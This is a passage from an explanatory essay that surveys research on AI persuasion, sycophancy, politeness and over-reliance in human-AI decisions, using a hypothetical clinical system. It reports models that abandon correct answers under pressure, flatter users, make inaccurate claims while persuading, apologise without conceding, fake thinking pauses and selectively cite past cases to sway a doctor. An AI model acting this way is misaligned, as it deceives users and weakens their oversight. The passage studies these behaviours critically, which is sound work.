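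Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and those of large language models were positively correlated on forecasting questions and social science data. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Developers who want AI systems to complement people may therefore have to train them to do so, as Byun and Wilder recommend. A system trained only for accuracy could get better at questions people already answer well.

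### Tests of remedies

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, and tested three of the forms of friction described earlier. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more from the designs, so friction could help less with the users who most need help.

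In Li and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered first, yet their confidence still moved towards the system's. The two results are compatible because committing to an answer can make someone more willing to defend it on that occasion, while repeated exposure to a partner's confidence gradually changes how sure they feel in general. A hospital that required Dr. Parker to record her view before seeing PE-TER's would get an independent answer from her, but her stated confidence might become less informative over the months.

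The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI systems performed together. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and co-authors (2021) in which explanations increased over-reliance. A plausible reason is that a system can produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If PE-TER marks where it detects a clot on a scan, the mark helps a doctor who can recognise when the spot is an ordinary blood vessel, but it may just make the answer look better supported to a doctor who can't.

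Over-reliance is also an incomplete measure of success. Suppose the doctor with 70% accuracy always follows the 95%-accurate system, and her hospital adds a delay to make her think. She now keeps her own answer in half of the cases where only she is right and in a tenth of the cases where only the system is right. This halves her over-reliance, but her accuracy drops from 95% to about 94%, because cases where only the system is right are about eight times as common as cases where only she is right. A remedy has to make people better at choosing when to disagree, not just make them disagree more often.

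Feedback might teach people to choose better. It reduced the shift in confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment but did not eliminate the equality bias in Mahmoodi and colleagues'. In many real decisions, people don't get feedback soon enough. If Dr. Parker withholds the blood thinner and the patient recovers, she still doesn't know whether the drug would have caused a bleed.

People and AI systems can also divide the work so that they don't judge the same question. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to each party in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be negative. Dr. Parker, for example, might let PE-TER estimate the risks of clotting and bleeding while she finds out what the patient wants. She wouldn't have to second-guess a better forecaster, but this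 would also remove a check on the forecasts.

Conversation may help too. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, pairs who talked made the most accurate decisions, and the gain was not explained by their confidence converging. Talking lets partners ask for reasons and discover when a confident answer rests on a mistake. People can now question an AI system this way, although a system that argues well may talk them out of a correct answer.

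### Questions without a right answer

All these experiments need questions with known correct answers. The odd patch was in one display or the other, and the person in the data set either earned more than $50,000 or didn't. Researchers use these answers to measure sensitivity, decide which partner is stronger and count how often people follow bad advice. But there is no known correct answer for how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept to avoid a clot, so nobody can calculate whether Dr. Parker has 0.41 of PE-TER's sensitivity on that question or say that she relied on it too much.

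Equal weighting may not be a bias when a decision depends on people's preferences. Bahrami gave Medical Xpress the example of people who live together and choose an energy supplier. If one of them understands money far better, the group should give that person's view more weight. But understanding tariffs does not entitle anyone to a larger say in whether to pay extra for renewable electricity. They all have to live with that decision, so they may owe one another an equal say. Bang and Frith similarly note that people may see majority voting as the fairest method when group members have very different preferences.

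An experiment could still measure how much an AI system shifts people's priorities. Researchers could give patients the same medical facts and randomly choose whether the system recommends avoiding clots or avoiding bleeding. If the patients' choices followed the recommendations, the system would have influenced what they treated as most important. This would not show that they chose badly, because the system might have reminded some of them of something they cared about. Asking them again a few weeks later, without the system, would at least show whether they still stood by their choice.

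## Experiments on argument and persuasion

Dr. Parker could have the time, the evidence and the right to object to PE-TER's recommendation, and still drop a good objection because PE-TER argued her out of it. Researchers have measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions in conversation. Many of these experiments use political questions, which have no agreed correct answer, so the results show how much people changed their minds but not whether they were right to.

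### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations in total. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

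In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a persuader about one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. They rated their agreement with the proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. The debaters shifted them by 6 points less than the AI systems, and the canvassers trailed the AI systems by about as much. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had outperformed them and see what it would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still shifted opinions by 4 points less than the AI systems.

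The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters for elections, but it would not help Dr. Parker much, because PE-TER's arguments only have to work until she signs the order.

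### More claims, less accuracy

The likeliest reason for the AI systems' success comes from earlier work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. They varied the models and how they trained and instructed them:

- An instruction to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.
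- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.
- In another method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, and made one small model about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.
- Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other researchers found a significant benefit from tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile, so this may depend on the kind of tailoring.

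The successful methods all led the models to make more factual claims, meaning statements that can be fact-checked, whether or not they are true. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions and models, not numbers of claims, so something else about fact-heavy replies could explain part of this link. But the same pattern appeared in the 2026 experiments, among both the human persuaders and the AI systems.

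Accuracy tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. Across all the 2025 conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate.

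False claims did not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce claim after claim runs out of true ones. The result is slightly reassuring, because it suggests a developer could demand accuracy without necessarily losing persuasiveness. But a developer who cares only about persuasion has no reason to keep the claims true.

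Companies can change how persuasive a system is through an ordinary update. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the version from the previous August, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the terms used earlier, this is developer's power, whether or not OpenAI intended the change.

### Is it speed or better argument?

An AI system could win arguments because it reasons better or because it produces more material in the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 experiments by making some AI systems write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

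| Persuader | Words per message | Wait before each message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |

When limited to a human pace and length, AI only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. This suggests that the AI systems' arguments were no better word for word than the debaters', and that without these limits the systems just made many more of them. *This House Debates AI* reports that an older model, Llama 3.1, was also roughly equal to skilled humans in formal debate, winning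 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, as judged by independent raters.

The restriction changed speed and length together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. None of these experiments changed speed alone or limited the number of claims. A researcher could separate the two by giving one group long messages after a 92-second wait and another group short messages immediately. A pause would protect people's judgment if the wait alone weakened the effect, but if only length mattered, Dr. Parker would be better off with a PE-TER limited to its three best reasons.

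Experiments on conspiracy theories provide some evidence about whether the length of an AI system's messages affects persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told an AI system to be brief. This halved its word count and cut the number of claims it made by about a third, but did not change how quickly it replied. The effect on people's beliefs did not detectably weaken. However, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and the shortened messages still averaged nearly 200 words.

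### Talking people out of false beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a useful comparison with politics because researchers can often say whether they are true. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI system's claims as true and none as false.

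*Science* later published an expression of concern about this paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect.

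People might have changed their minds because an AI system seemed neutral or authoritative, which would be deference. *Just the Facts* tested this by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first of its two experiments, belief fell by this much on a 100-point scale:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
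| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points. So deference probably explains a small part of the effect, and most of it came from the reasons the system gave. The warning did not detectably protect people, so a label telling Dr. Parker that PE-TER is arguing for its own recommendation might not help much either.

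In the second experiment, one tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points and a full conversation by 14.6, while a chat about an unrelated topic reduced it by 1.4. Of the people who began the full conversation thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false. An average shift of 14 points is large for a persuasion experiment, but most of these people still believed their theory afterward, though often with less confidence.

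### Learning or losing power

Someone who gives up a false belief because of good evidence against it has learned something, and will probably decide better next time. If a system talks her out of a correct objection, the objection never affects the outcome, and she may not know that she has lost anything. The two experiences could feel the same to her, but three tests help to distinguish them.

The most obvious question is whether the claims were true. Accuracy was very high in the 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories but poor in the fact-heavy political conversations. Even true claims can mislead if they are selectively presented. For example, PE-TER could cite six sound studies that favour a full dose and leave out four that favour monitoring.

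Participants in the 2026 political experiments also had too little time to check the claims they were given. They received about 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, while also reading and replying. Checking each claim for two minutes would have taken over an hour. They could not pick out the doubtful claims by instinct either. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

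Dr. Parker is better placed, since she can look up the patient's kidney results and knows some of the research. But she can't check a comparison with thousands of earlier patients if PE-TER shows only the conclusion. An existing independent audit of such comparisons would help, because she wouldn't have to check everything herself. Her confidence should then come from the audit, not from how convincing PE-TER sounds.

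The remaining test is whether the system would have argued the other side equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system persuades a doubter 60% of the time when its side is right and 50% of the time when its side is wrong. If either side was equally likely to be right at the start, a person it has persuaded has a 55% chance of now being right (0.60/1.10). If the system persuaded doubters 10% of the time when its side was wrong, that chance would be 86% (0.60/0.70).

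In the political experiments, the models argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, on issues that included both left-wing and right-wing proposals. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a similar study in which researchers randomly gave voters a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. When a chatbot's side is chosen at random, its arguing for that side is no evidence that the side is right.

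Even the conspiracy conversations may fail this test. In 2026, Costello and co-authors released another preprint, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. If that is right, people who gave up a false theory were partly lucky in the instructions their chatbot had received. They still learned something, because the evidence they heard was good. But their change of mind depended on the people who wrote the instructions, and they could not see the power those people had over them.

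The third test needs a qualification, because even a good doctor can argue either side of a case, and this is not a fault. What matters is how the system came to take its side. If PE-TER recommends a full dose because it weighed the evidence, the recommendation is informative, however well PE-TER could have defended monitoring. If its maker tuned it to favour the drug, the recommendation is much less informative. Dr. Parker could also ask PE-TER to make the best case for monitoring. If she found both cases equally convincing, she should stop relying on how convinced she feels and go back to the evidence.

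### From paid conversations to real decisions

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers who had agreed to a typed conversation with a stranger. Apart from the £1 bonus, nothing depended on their conclusions, and they had no decision to make about the policy they discussed. Most of them probably knew much less about that policy than a doctor knows about blood thinners. Over repeated conversations, the persuasive effect could grow or people could learn to resist it, and the experiments do not show which.

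In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to politics. He reports that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted with chatbots replied, and that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterm elections and then did worse than the polls predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect votes. The response rate is more telling, because it suggests that the hard part is getting people to listen. That obstacle is mostly absent in joint decisions, where someone like Dr. Parker has to read what PE-TER writes as part of her job.

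In an experiment closer to joint decision-making, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made judgments after seeing an AI system's prediction, with or without an explanation from a language model. With explanations, they relied on the predictions more, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their accuracy barely changed. This result was exploratory, but it fits the earlier evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance.

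Average accuracy can hide this loss. In the earlier example, where the doctor is 70% accurate and the system 95%, the doctor is right and the system wrong in 35 of every 1,000 scans. If the system persuaded her to drop every objection, her accuracy would rise to 95%, but she would also drop the 35 objections that were correct. The test suggested earlier, which uses deliberately wrong recommendations, could measure this loss if doctors answered first and the system then argued for its wrong answer.

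## How polite conduct can hide a difference in power

A system can get its way without winning the argument. PE-TER could thank Dr. Parker for her objection, apologise for any confusion and leave the full dose on the screen. She might think it had accepted her point, because thanks and apologies between people are often a clue to who has given way, and she has spent her life learning to read them.

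### Face, rank and disagreement

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word *face* for the good image of themselves that people claim in front of others. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he argued that people cooperate to protect each other's face. When somebody causes offence, the offended person points it out, the offender apologises or explains, and the offended person accepts. This small ritual can restore good relations without settling who was right.

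Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built on this idea in *Politeness* (1987). They call criticisms, orders and other acts that endanger someone's face *face-threatening acts*, and use a simple sum for how much politeness such an act calls for:

W = D + P + R

People tend to be more polite when what they are saying poses a greater threat to the listener's self-image. That threat grows with the social distance between speaker and listener, the listener's power over the speaker, and how serious the act is in their culture. A junior doctor who thinks a consultant has chosen the wrong dose will probably begin with "I may have misread this, but". A consultant who thinks the same about a junior can just point out the mistake. Heavy politeness is therefore a clue that the speaker has less power than the listener, but an unreliable one, because social distance and the seriousness of the act also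 make people more polite.

The conversation analyst John Heritage distinguished in 2012 between a person's *epistemic status*, which is their right to know something or their access to it, and their *epistemic stance*, which is how certain they sound. Trouble starts when a speaker sounds certain about something that the listener regards as theirs to know. PE-TER would cause such trouble if it announced that the patient wasn't really worried about bleeding. Anita Pomerantz showed in 1984 that people tend to delay and soften their disagreements, often by agreeing with part of what the other person said.

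All these clues are weaker when they come from an AI system. Developers generally train chatbots to be polite to everyone, so their politeness does not depend on P. A person who apologises admits a fault, and others will expect them to act differently afterwards. A chatbot can apologise repeatedly without consequences for itself. Hedging can also mean little. If PE-TER writes that a full dose "might be worth considering" when that dose is already selected on the order form, the modest wording does not reduce its influence.

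### Fourteen models under challenge

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how far politeness and concession go together in AI models. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After a model answered, a simulated user objected in one of six ways:

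| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." | All questions |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All questions |
| Established knowledge | Whether experts agree | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
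| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| Accountability | The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

Each challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, which made 2,310 scenarios. Fourteen models produced 32,340 replies to the challenges. Another AI model then coded each reply on four separate layers:

| Layer | Result |
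|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Who has authority | The model 75.0%, an outside expert or the user 25.0% |
| Social manner | Validated the user 85.1%, neutral 12.6%, pushed back 2.3% |
| Support offered | Reasoning 55.9%, named evidence 12.0%, a bare assertion or vague appeal 32.1% |

*Validating* the user includes apologising, praising the objection and expressing agreement. Since 85% of replies validated the user and 65% kept the original claim, at least half of all replies did both.

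About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. The model kept its claim in 59% of those replies and in 68% of the rest. An apology is therefore only weak evidence that the model has changed its claim, since it did so in 41% of replies with an apology and about 32% of those without. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones, with no matching rise in revised claims. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the models responded to the seriousness of the offence by repairing the relationship.

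The models differed widely:

- GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small, older DeepSeek model in 40%.
- When Grok 4.1, Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 72B apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models conceded more often than they held firm when they apologised, so the same words were a better clue to a real change.
- Told that a fact was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than it usually did. Told that its advice could do harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 25 points less often than usual.

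These differences did not follow the models' general capability, so a user can't assume that a better model's apologies are more informative.

Who ended up with authority depended most on the kind of question. Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 6% of replies about facts and 3% of replies about explanations, but in 28% of replies about advice and 57% of those about health advice. Sending a worried patient to a doctor may be exactly right, but a model can also use a referral to drop a sensible recommendation without saying whether the objection to it was sound. Being told to ask a doctor also doesn't help a user who is one, such as Dr. Parker.

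### Firm or misleading?

It is often right to keep a claim when someone challenges it. Alnasser and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct. The simulated user objected to correct answers too, because its challenges were templates that didn't depend on the answer. An adviser should keep a correct answer when told, without a reason, that it is "completely false". Explanations and advice have no single correct answer to check against, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the models kept their claims without good reason in those cases.

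The 85% figure also covers two very different kinds of reply. When a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model said the user was right, repeated that the wall fell in 1989 and apologised for the error. When a user called a correct answer about the length of a US presidential term baseless, another model said it understood the user's scepticism, then cited the article of the Constitution that sets the term at four years. The researchers coded both replies as validating the user and keeping the claim.

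The second reply is courteous but firm. The user can see that the model still disagrees and can check why. The first is at best confusing, because it sounds like a concession but doesn't concede anything about the facts. This does little harm when the disagreement is about a date that anyone can look up. But if PE-TER told Dr. Parker that she was right about the bleeding risk and left the full dose selected, she could sign the order believing that it had taken her point into account. A reply conceals a disagreement if an attentive listener would misjudge whether the system had changed its position. Sorting the replies by that test would give a much better estimate of the problem than the 85% and 65% figures do.

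Some of the coding is also uncertain. When two people independently coded 100 replies, they agreed on what happened to the claim in 69% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. Kept claims were hard to distinguish from softened ones. Merging kept with softened claims, and dropped with replaced claims, raised kappa to 0.67. The finding that the models kept their claim in some form in about 83% of replies is therefore more reliable than the finding that they left it unchanged in 65%. Apologies were much easier to code. The main AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the fourteen models and so graded its own replies, but a second judge's ratings showed the same overall pattern.

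The study has two larger gaps. It had no human users, so it did not measure whether people mistake an apology for a correction, as Alnasser and colleagues worry they may. The challenges also gave no reasons. Disagreement is meaningful only if good reasons can change the outcome, and a model that ignores "that's baseless" might still respond well to "this patient has bled twice before". A better test would have some users give the model a good reason and others a bad one, then ask them whether they thought it had changed its answer.

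### Giving way without a reason

Sycophancy is the opposite failure. The system apologizes and actually changes its answer to please the user, even though the original answer was good.

Suppose the doctor who reads 70% of scans correctly works with the system that reads 95% correctly, and the system defers whenever she objects. Every final answer is hers, so they are right 70% of the time. Their agreement is also useless as a check. When they judged independently, they were wrong in only about 2% of the cases where they agreed, but now they always agree and are wrong 30% of the time.

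The doctor may notice none of this. She has the final say, wins every argument and gets thanked for her corrections. By most outward signs she has more power than a doctor whose system argues back, but she no longer gets a second opinion that would help her use that power.

A change of answer isn't always sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, in which pressure turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, from *progressive* sycophancy, in which an incorrect answer becomes correct. Researchers also study *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of the user's face in Goffman's sense. A model may comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise without changing any factual answer.

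People seem to like sycophantic AI. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a personal conflict with the help of a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. The sycophantic model made them 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a hypothetical conversation and 10% less willing in a live chat. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of this effect. People still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that wants high user ratings therefore has a reason to build a system that rarely tells users they are wrong.

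### How often models give way now

The best-known figure for how often models change their answers when challenged is out of date. In 2023, Laban and co-authors found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models working as agents changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked the same question, and 15% to 34% when given false counter-claims. The tasks and models differed, so the fall from 46% is only a rough sign of progress. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy on an older set of tests in a very small sample of recent models, but it still found plenty of social sycophancy.

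How often an AI gives in to a mistaken user depends heavily on the model. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges. A simulated student insisted that the work was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems the models had solved themselves, they rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. Skill at solving the problems only partly predicted which models would do so.

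The student's message also claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. If true, that would be evidence that the solution was wrong, and a human tutor might well hesitate. But the tutor could also check the work, as these models were able to do. Apostolakis and colleagues did not include a version in which the student asked neutrally about the correct solution, so some of the rejections may reflect a habit of finding faults rather than pressure from the student.

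Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, dealt with that problem by running every conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with the objection deleted. Models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. If a model changes 30% of its answers after an objection and 20% without one, to take invented numbers, the objection accounts for only 10 percentage points. They tested eleven frontier models on 240 short moral stories, asking whether what the narrator did was wrong. These are the effects for four of the models, in percentage points:

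| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model that hardly reacts to one kind of objection may give way easily to the other, since the two reactions were almost uncorrelated across the models. A single sycophancy score would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital. PE-TER might give Dr. Parker an honest second opinion if she asked whether it was sure, but simply agree with her if she said she would rather monitor the patient.

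The effects were also about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were nearly evenly split. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and its answers did not change at all. Some change on close questions is reasonable, since another person's opinion should count for more when one's own is barely formed. But Dr. Parker also most needs an independent view on close questions, and a model that adopts hers can't provide one.

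Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviors. The written reasoning can help a user tell a correction from giving in to pressure. If PE-TER changes its recommendation, it should be able to identify the fact that led to the change.

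### Pauses and typing signs

Some designers also hide a chatbot's speed by making it wait before replying or by displaying the moving dots that normally show a person is typing. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018), an early experiment, compared a customer-service chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delays grew with the complexity of the messages. People found the slower chatbot more human, felt more as if someone was there and were more satisfied. Preliminary results in *The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) suggested that graphical typing signs also increased this sense of presence, but only among people new to chatbots.

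Telling people they are talking to a machine does not necessarily remove the effect of its human-like behaviour. *Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on giving chatbots human-like typing behaviour, describes earlier experiments in which delays made chatbots seem more human even to participants who had been told. It also cites a finding that variable response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice.

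In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in the United States did three writing or advice tasks with help from the language model GPT-4o. The assistant began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. The longer delays did not improve the replies.

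On a seven-point scale, people rated the assistant's thoughtfulness at 5.76 when it took 2 seconds to respond, 6.09 when it took 9 and 6.11 when it took 20. They also found it more useful at 9 seconds than at 2. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people also read a chatbot's displayed thinking time as effort. Some users of a chatbot designed for emotional support felt it was pausing to think about them.

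The differences were small, and the tasks were low-stakes. The result still matters for Dr. Parker, because people often pause before disagreeing, and a pause suggests that they have considered what the other person said. If PE-TER held back its standard reply for nine seconds, she might think it had spent that time weighing her objection, even though it had finished processing the objection after one second.

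Deliberate pauses are also a form of friction meant to help people think for themselves. But only five participants in Tan and colleagues' study described using the wait productively, for example to plan their next question. A pause would probably need to come with a task, such as writing down one's own view. Whether a pause deceives users depends on what they know about it. A screen that displays "You have 20 seconds to record your own recommendation" imposes the same wait as a false "analysing your case" message, but doesn't mislead users about what the machine is doing. Tan and colleagues recommend telling users when designers have chosen the timing to influence them, or letting users control the timing.

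### "I", "we" and the friendly tone

Human-like language raises similar problems, but not all of it misleads. "I recommend a full dose" makes it clear that the recommendation comes from PE-TER. The impersonal "a full dose is recommended" would be less human-like but also less candid, because someone could mistake it for hospital policy. "I know how worrying this is" can mislead, because it claims an understanding of worry that the system may not have.

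The most problematic polite wording is "we." When an AI system tells a clinician "We've settled on a full dose," it suggests that the two share a stake in the outcome and decided together, even if the clinician only clicked to accept. The wording also makes a later objection look like going back on an agreement. Yet only the clinician has to answer for the decision if the order harms the patient.

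Friendly language could matter because a sense of human presence is associated with trust. In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust* (2020), people imagined using chatbots for their finances. The more they felt that someone was there, the more they trusted the chatbot and the less they worried about privacy. Felt presence accounted for about 18% of the variation in trust. The chatbots were imaginary and the result is a correlation, so trusting people may simply imagine friendlier chatbots. But if presence does increase trust, a friendly manner would lead people to trust a system more without making it any more reliable.

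### Who remembers what happened

An AI system's friendly reference to a past conversation can also hide an inequality in memory. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that human relationships have always relied on both people forgetting. Forgotten quarrels are easier to forgive, and neither person can keep bringing up everything the other once said. An AI system, however, can keep a searchable record of every exchange. Dorri and Zwick define *memory power asymmetry* as an imbalance of power that arises when one party is much better able to record, keep, retrieve and connect their shared history. That party is usually the company behind the system.

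They describe four ways in which such a memory becomes power:

- The system can choose which episodes to bring up when a decision is due.
- It can control the story of what happened. A customer who disputes a refused loan may face years of archived conversations with no record of her own.
- People come to depend on its memory, and leaving for a competitor means losing it.
- The record gradually becomes a map of a person's weaknesses.

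Suppose Dr. Parker has overruled PE-TER 40 times in five years, and three of those patients later had a dangerous clot. When she objects again, PE-TER replies that it values her caution and mentions the three cases. Everything in the reply is true and considerate. She can't remember the other 37 patients well enough to answer, and she may not realise that PE-TER chose which cases to mention. A ruder system with the same memory would have the same power over her, but she might be more on her guard.

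Dorri and Zwick's conceptual paper includes the untested prediction that a moderate amount of AI memory improves people's well-being, while a great deal of it across many parts of life makes them feel watched and dependent.

Their preference for forgetting suits a companion chatbot better than a hospital system. Dr. Parker's patient would want PE-TER to remember every bleed. A full record can also protect the weaker party, for instance if Dr. Parker later has to prove that she objected to a dose. In such cases, the remedy is equal access to the record, which they also propose. If Dr. Parker could search all 40 cases as easily as PE-TER can, she could reply that 37 of the patients had no dangerous clot. She could also check whether PE-TER had summarised the cases correctly.

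### The case for good manners

Making AI systems rude would not solve this problem. A blunt system can still be wrong, be sycophantic about facts or hide its defaults, and it may scare off the people whose objections matter most. A junior doctor who gets a curt answer the first time she questions PE-TER may not question it again. Courtesy makes it easier to object. It also makes losing an argument less humiliating, so people can more easily change their minds for good reasons.

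Manners may also have moral value of their own. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in "Appearing Respectful" (1999) that polite conduct directly acknowledges that someone deserves respect. If a machine has no attitudes, its courtesy can't express its own respect. It could still express the hospital's, as a well-worded letter does, provided the hospital treats patients and staff with respect. The courtesy only imitates respect if, for example, the system thanks doctors for objections that nobody reads.

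The most practical argument for courtesy is that an AI system can be polite without misleading anyone. PE-TER can acknowledge Dr. Parker's concern, say that it still recommends a full dose, and give its reasons. That reply is as polite as an empty apology and takes no longer to read.

### What candour would require

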